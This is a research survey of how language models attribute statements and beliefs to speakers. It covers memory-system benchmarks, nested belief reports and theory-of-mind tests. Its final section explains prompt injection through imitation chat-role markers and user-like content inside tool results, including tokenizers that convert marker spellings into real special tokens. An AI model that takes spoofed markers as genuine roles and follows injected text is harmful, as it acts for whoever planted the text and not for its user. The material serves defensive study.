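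### How a summary loses the speaker

Rereading months of chat for every question is slow and expensive, so many assistants use a memory system. The system extracts short statements from messages as they arrive, stores them, and retrieves a few to answer each question. If Sarah writes that Mike hates the new venue, the system might store "Sarah hates the new venue" or "the group dislikes the new venue". Both statements keep the topic but misstate whose opinion it is.

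*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) measured this loss on 43 simulated group chats with 4 to 30 members. Of the 1,031 questions, 80 test attribution. In these, two members say similar things in their own ways, and the model has to choose which one expressed a particular view. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in every condition.

| What the model received | Attribution questions | Questions about one person's habits or preferences |
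|---|---|---|
| The ten most relevant original messages | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| The whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Statements from four existing memory systems | 0.25–0.46 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Statements filed under the person they are about | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The conversations average only about 6,800 tokens, so they would easily have fit into the model's context. The memory systems lost the information when they converted the messages into statements. Because of a fault in the first version of the test, the program passed messages one at a time to Mem0, a widely used memory system, without their senders, and Mem0 stored statements such as "User likes X" for everybody in the group. Owolabi corrected this before the final run, but Mem0 still scored only 0.31 on attribution.

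Lost names don't account for the whole difference. The memory systems also did much worse on the questions about one person, so they must have dropped content as well. Owolabi's own variant, in the last row, also reduces messages to short statements, but it files each one under the person it is about and keeps the sender's name with it. It scored almost as well as the original messages on both kinds of question, so a conversation can be condensed without losing track of who said what.

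All four memory systems still scored lower than using the original messages on the full benchmark when better models, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions. Owolabi also had GPT-4o extract the statements for the best of the four. That system then answered 12 of the 19 attribution questions correctly, up from 10, but its overall score did not improve.

*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed around this difficulty. The system has two stores. One contains every original message with its sender, time and channel. The other contains statements derived from the messages, with separate fields for the source (who provided the information) and the owner (whom it concerns). For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. Without separate fields, a system can easily turn Alice's belief about Bob into something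 Bob said himself.

Each statement also has a link to the messages that support it and a label showing whether it concerns a person or the group, so that one member's objection is not mistaken for the group's view. When a fact changes, the system adds a new statement and keeps the old one. To answer a question, it searches both stores and gives the results to a language model.

Zheng and colleagues tested two newer models on the attribution questions from SocialMemBench. Their settings differ from Owolabi's, so the scores are not directly comparable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

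| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Messages found by keyword search | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| HippoRAG, another memory system | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| A-MEM, another memory system | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| The whole conversation | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

With DeepSeek, SpeakerMem-R1's accuracy rose to 90.0% when the researchers switched off a step that searches again if the first results seem insufficient. That is 8 more correct answers out of 80, so these differences are uncertain. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 answered only one more question correctly than the model did when given the whole conversation. If a conversation fits into the context, a good model can apparently attribute messages about as well by reading all of it as by using SpeakerMem-R1.

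The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested it on SocialMemBench and two benchmarks of much longer simulated workplace chats, EverMemBench and *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The scores are percentages across all question types.

| Version | SocialMemBench | GroupMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system, better of two settings | 69.2 | 47.9 | 61.9 |
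| Without the derived statements | 54.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 |
| Without the original messages | 42.6 | 33.2 | 38.3 |
| Without statements about the group | 65.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Without statements about individuals | 63.7 | 41.1 | 54.9 |

Removing the original messages hurt performance the most on all three benchmarks, which is a good reason to keep them. But this doesn't show how much the speaker labels matter, because the system also lost the exact wording and the surrounding conversation. No version kept the messages and removed only the names.

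Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to write the derived statements. During training, a statement with the wrong source or owner counted as a failure even if its content was right. On ten unseen group chats, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 68.2%, compared with 71.5% when a much larger model wrote the statements. Part of the reward depended on answering questions correctly, so the rule about sources and owners may not be the only reason for the gain.

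### Tests over long histories

The best-known tests of long conversational memory hardly test attribution. LoCoMo consists of two-person conversations with about 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval consists of chats between one user and an assistant, with 115,000 tokens in one version and 1.5 million in another. LongMemEval reports that accuracy fell by 30% to 60% when the history spanned several sessions. But when one user talks to one assistant, the turns alternate, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, the author's label carries no information.

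Results on LoCoMo also suggest that keeping speakers apart is not the benchmark's main difficulty. Zheng and colleagues report that SpeakerMem-R1 answered 70.9% of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions correctly. It answered 77.9% of the questions about a single fact correctly, but only 41.1% of those that combine several facts. Without the deliberately misleading questions, it scored 67.3%, while LightRAG, a general retrieval system that does not treat speakers specially, scored 79.9%.

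MRCR, a multi-round coreference test, is closer to attribution because the model must keep similar passages apart and remember which turn each belongs to. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the assistant's reply to a particular one. However, all the replies come from the same assistant, so the model never has to distinguish between speakers.

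Yang and colleagues built GroupMemBench so that people's identities would matter. It contains about 120,000 simulated messages from four industries, and each question comes from a particular employee. The right answer can depend on who asks. For example, a "token" is a piece of text to someone who works on language software, but a credential to a colleague who designs login systems. Other questions refer to "my" plans or preferences, so the system must know who is asking before it can search for the answer.

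The best memory system they tested got 46.0% of the questions right, and simple keyword search got 43.2%. On questions about facts that had changed, the best score was 27.1%. The scores are low partly because the researchers made the questions deliberately hard, revising each one until an ordinary retrieval system failed to answer it. The questions were still hard for a newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, which scored 46.2% with keyword search and 42.7% with SpeakerMem-R1 in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

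EverMemBench shows the effect of length more clearly. Owolabi reports that its developers asked Gemini 3 Flash questions that require several pieces of evidence. The model got 88.4% right when given only the relevant passages and 26.5% when given the full conversation history, which averages 845,000 tokens.

### Distance, similar speakers and lost labels

A model can attribute a line in a long conversation to the wrong person for at least three reasons. The speaker's label may be far from the words, many people in the conversation may say similar things, or the text that reaches the model may lack the label. Longer conversations tend to have more speakers and to need more condensing, so these causes are hard to separate unless researchers vary one and hold the others fixed. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to doing this, with scores in per cent.

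| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | Scores | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemBench: relevant passages or full history | Amount of surrounding text | Questions and model | 88.4 and 26.5 | The model also has to find the evidence |
| Owolabi: ten messages or whole conversation | Amount of surrounding text | Attribution questions, model and labels | 82 and 75 | The search can miss the right message |
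| Owolabi: original messages or stored statements | Whether names survive | Attribution questions and answering model | 82 and 25–46 | Content is missing too |
| Kwon and colleagues: correct or automatic transcript | Accuracy of labels | Recordings, content questions and model | 95.8 and 78.6 | Misheard words |
| Lee and colleagues: original clip or both clips | Voice of one sentence | Words and their order | 96.2 and 47.6 | Synthetic speech |
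| Kim and colleagues: few or many participants | Number of speakers | Model and memory method | Falls with more speakers | Different scenes and questions |

The evidence is strongest for lost labels, because Owolabi's variant restored most of the accuracy by changing how the system files statements. But none of Owolabi's conditions removes only the names. *MP-Bench* does remove only the names from its dialogues, but it does this to check the dialogues, not to measure the effect of missing names.

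None of the comparisons increases the distance between a speaker's label and the speaker's words. Chat messages are mostly short and start with the sender's name, so the name is close to the words even in a history of a million tokens. A longer history only increases the distance between the message and the question. But in a long email or web page, the only mention of the author may be thousands of tokens before a given sentence. The researchers who lengthened the context for novels stopped at 2,000 tokens, where the extra text improved attribution.

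The effect of many similar speakers is the least clear. Kim and colleagues found lower accuracy in scenes with more participants, but those scenes also differ in what happens and in what can be asked about them. On SocialMemBench, GPT-4o-mini, given the whole conversation, scored 0.48 on groups of 4 to 6 people, 0.26 on groups of 8 to 10 and 0.40 on groups of 15 to 30. The larger groups had longer conversations and different questions, so we can't isolate the effect of the number of speakers from these scores either.

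None of these benchmarks mixes documents, quotations and chat turns at controlled lengths, although an assistant like Ruth's has to read all three together. Researchers could test this by placing one quotation in an email and asking the model who said it. They could then vary the distance from the quotation to the speaker's name, the number of other people quoted, or whether the name appears at all, changing one factor at a time.

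## Reading nested perspectives

Even when a speaker's name is right next to their words, a model can misread a report that contains another report. For example, Tom's email might quote Anil, who passes on an order from Mrs Hale. To summarise the email correctly, the model has to track who is reporting whom and notice that the three don't all agree.

### The source chain

A source chain records who is reporting whose view, starting with the author. Tom writes that Anil says Mrs Hale wants the delivery cancelled, so her order has the chain Tom > Anil > Mrs Hale. When the assistant passes this on to Ruth, it adds itself to the front of the chain.

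Everyone in the chain has their own commitment to the content, meaning how far they vouch for it.

| Content | Source chain | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anil rang from the warehouse | Tom | Tom asserts it |
| Mrs Hale told Anil to cancel the delivery | Tom > Anil | Anil asserts it; Tom only passes it on |
| The delivery should be cancelled | Tom > Anil > Mrs Hale | Mrs Hale wants it; Anil has doubts; Tom takes no position |
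| Mrs Hale has the wrong week | Tom > Anil | Anil thinks so; Tom takes no position |

A reporter's choice of verb can show whether they accept the belief they are reporting. If Tom had written "Anil has realised that she has the wrong week", Tom would also be saying that she has the wrong week. "Anil imagines that she has the wrong week" would attribute the same belief to Anil but suggest that Tom doubts it.

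Suppose Ruth asks whether Anil thinks Mrs Hale has the right week, and the assistant wrongly answers yes. It may have mistaken Mrs Hale's view for Anil's. It may have checked the order book, found that Mrs Hale is right, and answered from that instead of from what Anil said. Or it may have read the email correctly and then reasoned badly. The wrong answer is the same in each case, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which mistake a model tends to make.

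### Belief corpora

For each event in a sentence of news text, FactBank (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) records whether the author presents it as a fact and whether each source the author cites does so. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The sentence's author presents it as a fact that Trurit said this but doesn't vouch for the phasing out, so the phasing out is "unknown" for the author and "true" for Trurit.

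MPQA, an older news corpus, also records nested sources, but for opinions and emotions. Most later belief corpora, such as CommitmentBank and the Italian ModaFact, cover only the author's commitment, so researchers have little material for testing whether models track what nested sources believe.

A system has to find the events and sources in a sentence from FactBank and label each event from each source's point of view. It gets credit only if source, event and label all match the annotation. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on this task without worked examples. The models did best when a small model trained on FactBank first picked out the events. The table shows some of those results as F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the annotations it finds.

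| Model | Author's commitments | Cited sources' commitments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 | 70.4 |
| o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 66.0 | 19.9 | 58.8 |

The overall scores don't show how badly the models did on cited sources, because most of the annotations concern the author. DeepSeek R1 and an earlier system trained on FactBank are only 2.5 points apart overall (72.0 and 69.5). Nobody had reported a separate score for cited sources before.

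Murzaku and Rambow also sorted R1's errors on cited sources. In 123 cases R1 gave the wrong source, often because it named the author instead of the person cited or failed to work out who "it" referred to. In another 150 it missed an event or added a superfluous one. Only 53 errors were wrong labels, such as treating the purchase as likely in "Mary offered to buy an apple". R1 therefore made more errors in identifying the source than in judging how committed that source was. If it named the author instead of the person cited in Tom's email, it would report that Tom thinks Mrs Hale has the wrong week.

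Some of the wrong sources may come from FactBank's conventions. The corpus marks a source by a single word, which for Trurit is "Inc.", so the researchers had GPT-4o convert the models' answers to this format. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers gave them one sentence at a time. This doesn't test a chain that spans several sentences, like the one in Tom's email, where one sentence introduces Anil and the next two quote him.

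### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A model often has its own information about a claim, which can interfere with reporting what somebody else believes. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

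The models did much better when the false belief was somebody else's. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the newer group starts with GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

| False belief | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| First person: "I believe that…" | 52.5 | 62.6 |
| Third person: "Mary believes that…" | 79 | 95 |

The newer models can evidently attribute a false belief to someone, since they did so for Mary 95% of the time. They had difficulty mainly when the believer was the user. Emails and news reports mostly contain third-person beliefs, like Anil's, so this result is more worrying for how a model treats its user's own statements than for how it reads documents.

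To find the cause, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, put the first-person questions to ten open-weight models and had another model classify a sample of the reasoning. In 43% of the sample, the reasoning was mainly about whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers with this kind of reasoning were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

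This correlation alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models got 48.3% of the questions about false claims right. Telling them to check the facts lowered this to 37.2%, and forbidding fact-checking raised it to 80.7%. Most of the failures therefore happened because the models answered whether the user was right, not because they misunderstood what the user believed.

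Accuracy also depended on how users worded the belief. When users said they "vaguely remember" something, accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones, but when they said they "seriously doubt" it, accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. When users said they were "80% confident" or less, the five largest models got at least 73% of the answers right for both true and false claims. When users said they were "100% confident", those models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and changed by less than 5 points on true ones.

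The low scores may partly reflect training to correct users' mistakes, which is usually desirable. "Do I believe that X?" is an odd question, and someone who asks it sincerely might welcome a correction. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. All their questions came immediately after the statement, but an assistant would more often have to recall a user's belief from much earlier in a conversation.

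Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models don't fully understand the difference between believing and knowing. Something has to be true for a person to know it, but not for them to believe it. If Tom writes "Anil knows that she has the wrong week", Tom also accepts that she has the wrong week, and a summary that changes "knows" to "thinks" leaves that out. "Thinks" can also suggest that the belief is false. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), both people and models were more inclined to expect a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the".

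### Who knows what

Anil says outright that he thinks Mrs Hale has the wrong week. But people often don't state their views, so a reader has to infer them from what each person has seen or heard. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want.

*FANToM* (2023) tests this ability with written conversations that people join and leave. One person might leave to get coffee and return without knowing what the others said in the meantime. The model reads the whole transcript, then answers questions about what that person believes, who could answer a particular question, and who has access to a particular piece of information. To answer correctly, it must not credit characters with knowing what they missed.

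A model can answer a question correctly by luck, so the strictest score counts a set of related questions only if the model gets all of them right. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure in 2023. The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the question sets, in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Humans scored 87.5% in the original study, though the rerun used a different grading method.

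Scores on single questions are higher. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, prompted to reason step by step, correctly answered 89% of FANToM's questions about one person's belief and 87% of those about what one person thinks another believes. The strict scores suggest that a model can do this well on single questions and still contradict itself about who knows what. The newer models did worst when they had to list everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well on every kind of question.

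The rerun's author describes two opposite errors. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as having heard the story. In another, GPT-5.5 left Cash out of a list of people who knew something, although Cash had been there when it came up. Both models misjudged who had heard the words, not who had said them, and the strict score counts the two errors the same way.

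The error count also includes answers that are arguably right. In one conversation, Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about a family tradition he described earlier. The model answered that he believes she does know, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

Testing perception and belief separately can help narrow down the cause of an error. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) adds labels to FANToM showing who perceived each remark. A tester can then check whether a model misidentifies who perceived a remark, or identifies them correctly but gives the wrong answer about what they believe.

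### How deep the nesting goes

Hi-ToM, another widely used test, varies the depth of nesting. Characters move an object between containers, enter and leave the room, and sometimes lie. A first-order question is where Amy thinks the object is, a second-order question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on up to the fourth order. Each question has 15 possible answers, so a guess is right about 7% of the time.

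Lei and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning step by step, correctly answered every first-order question and 84% of the fourth-order ones. GPT-5.4 scored 89% on first-order questions and 71% on fourth-order ones, with its lowest score, 60%, on second-order questions. The researchers then built RecToM, a method in which the model works through each perspective in turn. It works out what Amy observed, then what Ben observed within Amy's version of events, and continues until it reaches the last person named. It then answers where the object is in that final version. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly.

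*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that few of the questions behind these scores require fourth-order reasoning, so the scores don't show that it is nearly solved. Suppose Anil and Mrs Hale see a van parked at the depot. Mrs Hale leaves, and Anil watches the driver move the van to the yard. Anil now thinks the van is in the yard, but he thinks Mrs Hale still thinks it is at the depot, where she last saw it. Each belief depends on a different event. If Mrs Hale had stayed and watched with Anil, both beliefs would depend on the move, and a model could answer the second-order question just by saying where the van is.

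You and colleagues turn this into a measure they call effective order. For a chain of *k* people, let *s*ⱼ be the latest event that settles what the first *j* people in the chain believe. The effective order is the number of different events among these:

> r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

In the example, *r* is 2 when Mrs Hale leaves and 1 when she stays. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4, and the average is about 2. In 85% of the 120 questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location, so a model can drop a link from the chain and still be marked correct.

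By the same measure, most questions about Tom's email are shallow, because one sentence can state several links. When Tom quotes Anil's opinion of Mrs Hale, the reader doesn't have to reconstruct who saw what. Low scores on deep belief questions therefore aren't evidence that a model would misread an ordinary chain of reports.

You et al. wrote a new test, HopToM, in which every layer depends on a different event. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first row covers stories and dialogues. The step-by-step row and the first row for HopTrace, the researchers' own method, cover stories only.

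| How the models answered | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Extended reasoning | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| HopTrace with extended reasoning | – | – | – | 83.2 | 85.8 |

RecToM averaged only 54.9% across the five orders, about the same as step-by-step reasoning. It also scored lower on Hi-ToM here than in Lei and colleagues' tests, averaging 72.0%. Part of the difference may come from Hi-ToM's answer key. Each question appears in two formats, and for 138 of the 600 questions the key lists different answers for the two copies, so a model that answers consistently can't get them all right.

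Fourth-order questions are hard for people too. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories answered about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly. The models had access to the text while answering, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people or models are better at these questions.

The table suggests that weak reasoning explains many of the errors, since the same models did far better when they had room to reason. An earlier study, *To Think or Not To Think* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. In it, reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones on Hi-ToM and two other tests, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on Hi-ToM as its reasoning effort rose. But where possible, the researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's errors cluster at that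 length, so some of its answers may have been cut off. The models were also older, and Hi-ToM's answer key may have lowered their scores.

HopTrace helps separate the causes. The language model reads the story once and records each event, including who observed it and who knew they had observed it. An ordinary program then looks up the latest relevant record for each link of the chain. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%, so the errors on those questions came from how the models had recorded the events.

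The researchers also had the language models do the lookup themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The weaker two could write useful records but could not reason over them reliably. All four models had scored between 74% and 78% on HopToM's main questions when the program did the lookup, so those scores did not show this difference.

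You et al. examined wrong answers from two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which answered directly. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter chain. For example, a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks might say what Amy thinks Ben thinks. R1 made a similar mistake on FactBank when it attributed a cited source's view to the author.

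### Free indirect speech

In free indirect speech, nothing marks the link between the author and the character. Suppose Tom's next email says, "Mrs Hale rang. The delivery was a disgrace, and nobody at the warehouse could count." The second sentence could be Tom's own complaint, but it is more likely Mrs Hale's, in which case its chain is Tom > Mrs Hale. A summary saying that Tom thinks the warehouse staff can't count would then be wrong and could cause trouble between Tom and Anil.

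A reader has to rely on the surrounding text, such as the phone call just before or the fact that Tom has never complained about the warehouse. Tone helps too, although single sentences from novels were weak evidence of who was speaking.

Researchers have rarely tested how well language models read nested perspectives. In the closest recent work, *Baselines for Detection and Classification of Discourse Presentation in English Narrative*, Di Polo, Ocal and Finlayson (2026) sorted clauses from English narratives into direct speech or writing, direct thought, indirect speech or writing, indirect thought, and plain narration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.71 but failed to identify indirect thought. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.88 overall but only 0.60 on indirect speech and writing.

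This scheme has no separate class for free indirect speech, and the systems did not have to name the speaker. But indirect thought often comes with a verb such as "thought" or "wondered", and a model that misses it despite this cue will probably find free indirect speech harder.

*Says Who?* (2024) uses language models to label focalization, the literary term for whose viewpoint a passage is told from. But a viewpoint label is less specific than a source chain, because a passage can follow Mrs Hale's viewpoint throughout and still contain sentences in which only the narrator is speaking. The novel corpus and PARC 3.0 don't help with free indirect speech either, because they depend on quotation marks or a cue such as "said", and the sentence about the warehouse has neither.

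## How models decide which message came from whom

Models get roles wrong in chats even though the template puts a role name at the start of every message. These names should make chat messages much easier to attribute than free indirect speech, where nothing in the text marks whose view is being expressed. The mistakes show which other cues models use.

### The reliable procedure

The reliable way to tell which role a piece of text came from is to go back to the latest genuine special token that opened a message and read the role name after it. Nothing inside the message can change the result. Every word of Tom's email is therefore tool output, and would be even if Tom had pasted in an old chat between Ruth and the assistant.

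To prove that two layers are enough for this, Edelman and colleagues choose the weights of a small transformer by hand. The model is writing a reply and has to work out whether the message before it came from the user or from a tool. In the first layer, every token collects information from the token directly before it. The word "user" at the start of a message therefore picks up a record that it follows a genuine marker, while the word "user" in the middle of an email does not. In the second layer, the model scores every earlier token *j* and reads the role from the one with the highest score:

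> score(j) = κ·j + β·(nⱼ + gⱼ + η·fⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *g*ⱼ is 1 if a genuine marker comes directly before it, and *f*ⱼ is 1 if ordinary text imitating a marker does. Otherwise these terms are 0. η sets how much weight the model gives to imitations, and it is 0 in the reliable procedure.

Suppose κ is 1 and β is 200. Ruth's request starts with "user" at position 3 and the tool result starts with "tool" at position 20. Both labels follow genuine markers, so they score 403 and 420. The word "user" inside the email, at position 60, scores only 260. The model correctly picks "tool". The first term of the formula gives the later of the two genuine labels a higher score, and β is large enough that a late position can't compensate for a missing marker. But if η were 1 and an imitation marker came before the word at position 60, that word would score 460,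 and the model would attribute the preceding text to Ruth.

The procedure also depends on software that keeps special tokens out of message content. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited the tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) of 256 widely downloaded open-weight chat models. By default, all of them converted the visible spelling of a marker into the real special token. An option meant to prevent this still left 56.6% of the tokenizers exposed, mostly because it skips many of the markers for tool calls and reasoning. On such a system, a document can introduce a real marker, and even the reliable procedure then gives the wrong answer. Edelman and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by ensuring that imitation markers always reach the model as ordinary text.

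### Why training need not produce it

If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, *f*ⱼ is always 0 and η drops out of the formula. A model that treats imitation markers as real then computes the same result on every training example as one that ignores them, so training does not favor either.

With different weights, the same small transformer can also predict the role from content instead of markers. It compares how often each word occurs in user messages and in tool results. A word three times as common in user messages adds log 3, or about 1.1, towards "user", and one three times as common in tool results adds the same amount towards "tool". The model averages these values over the end of the preceding message. Edelman and colleagues prove that errors become rarer as the average includes more words.

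All three rules work on ordinary conversations. They give different answers only when a tool result contains text typical of a user (misleading content), imitation markers (misleading structure), or both.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Misleading structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the role after any marker, genuine or imitation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
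| Read the role after a genuine marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The result in the first row holds with high probability, given enough text, and the other two hold for every conversation up to a chosen length. The proofs show what a transformer can compute, but not which rule it will learn.

### "Who Said What"

Edelman and colleagues ran a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues current models use. Models answer their yes-or-no question about whether the message containing a short snippet was a tool result, but the conversations now contain misleading cues.

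The examples with misleading content came from real conversations between users, assistants and tools, with several consecutive messages merged into one. A single tool result might then contain a search result, the assistant's comment on it and a second search result. The snippet came from the middle part, which originally had a different role. There were no imitation markers, so a model could go wrong only by judging the snippet by its style or meaning.

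The test of misleading structure used random text from the web in every message to remove content cues, with imitation markers and a false role name around part of a message. Each model was tested with several styles of imitation, and the reported result came from the most effective one.

Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes when the structure was misleading, but hardly ever when the content was. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading structure. Choosing the best imitation for each model makes the structure condition harder, but this applies to both models, so it can't explain why their weaknesses differ.

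Edelman and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they word the question, and that a model may use different cues in different contexts. The two models may therefore differ less than they appear to. The test covers only whether a message was a tool result, so it can't show whether a model confuses its user's messages with its own. The results on content do agree with those of Ye and colleagues, who used role probes and found that style can outweigh the label inside a model.

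### Recognizing its own messages

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell who wrote a message from its role label alone. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions with no instructions, role names, "I" or "you". They placed each one at the start of a conversation, as an assistant, user or system message, and asked the model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The possible answers were the model itself, the user and the system.

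A model counted as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the same text in either of the other two roles. Only 7 of 25 open-weight models did. The table shows the percentage of "you" answers for some of the models.

| Model | Reasoning first? | Assistant message | User or system message, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
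| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 97 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 96 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 77 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 46 | 3 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | Yes | 17 | 5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | No | 66 | 59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | No | 4 | 14 |

Moonlight identifies most messages as its own regardless of their label, while Qwen3.5-27B identifies almost none as its own. But Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes when Edelman and colleagues asked it about tool results in ordinary conversations. The two studies asked different questions, but we would expect these results from a model that judges mainly by content, because Li and colleagues gave it no content to judge by.

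The test started with a message from the assistant, which may have made it harder because few real conversations start that way. When Li and colleagues instead presented the message as a reply to a user's request, 5 of 17 models recognized their own messages, including Gemma-4-31B, which had failed the first version.

Even a model that passes may not be relying on the role name. The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages only. Removing this block lowered the model's average probability of answering "you" without reasoning from 0.79 to 0.10, although the role name was still there. With reasoning, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its own messages. Qwen3.5-27B has the same architecture, but its template adds no such block. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from formatting, though the 63% result suggests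 that training matters too.

Asking a model directly who wrote a message can also underestimate its ability to use the label. Li and colleagues had some of the models play a guessing game in which a message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and make a guess if the user wrote it. In a preliminary check of eight games per version, GLM-5.3-Flash always responded correctly, although it identified fewer than half of its own messages when asked directly. EXAONE, which barely met the criterion for recognizing its own messages, nearly always acted as if it had chosen the number, regardless of who wrote the message.

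### A toy training run

Nobody outside the large AI companies can watch how a model like GPT-5.4 learns to rely on particular cues, so Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers from scratch on artificial conversations made of arbitrary tokens. User messages use some tokens more often than others, and tool messages use a different mix. The mix in the assistant's replies depends on whether the preceding message came from the user or a tool, so the model's predictions for the reply show which role it assigned to that message.

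The training had three stages, modeled on how companies train chat models:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the documents ran the messages together without any separators. The other 10% used role names and markers made of ordinary tokens, as a transcript on a web page might.
2. In instruction tuning, all conversations had genuine special tokens, and content always matched the role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the documents contained user messages with typical tool content or tool messages with typical user content. The correct reply still depended on the message's true role.

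The ordinary markers from pretraining later served as the imitations. The model had learned in pretraining that these markers separate messages, and they did not appear in the second or third stage, so nothing in those stages taught it otherwise.

After instruction tuning, the model was almost perfect on ordinary conversations and on misleading structure, but it failed when the content was misleading, with or without imitation markers. This matches the first row of the table of rules. The model's attention also went almost entirely to nearby content rather than the markers.

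Adversarial training made the model accurate on misleading content, but it now failed on misleading structure, which it had previously handled well. Combining both cues still misled it nearly as well as before the training. The model now fit the second row of the table instead of the first. It attended to the latest role name at the apparent start of a message, whether the marker before it was genuine or an imitation. Edelman and colleagues averaged these attention patterns over 64 training runs, and models with three layers gave similar results.

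The adversarial examples had trained the model not to rely on content, and the easiest alternative was a rule about structure that it had partly learned in pretraining. This could explain why a current model resists many familiar injections but still treats imitation markers as real. The explanation is tentative because the toy conversations have at most 256 tokens and no meaning. Real text gives a model many more cues, and a company may include imitation markers in its training data.

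### Resistance to one cue barely transfers

Edelman and colleagues then checked the idea on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy on "Who Said What" questions with misleading content and another on questions with imitation markers. They tested both on tasks, question wordings and kinds of injection that neither had seen in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

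| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
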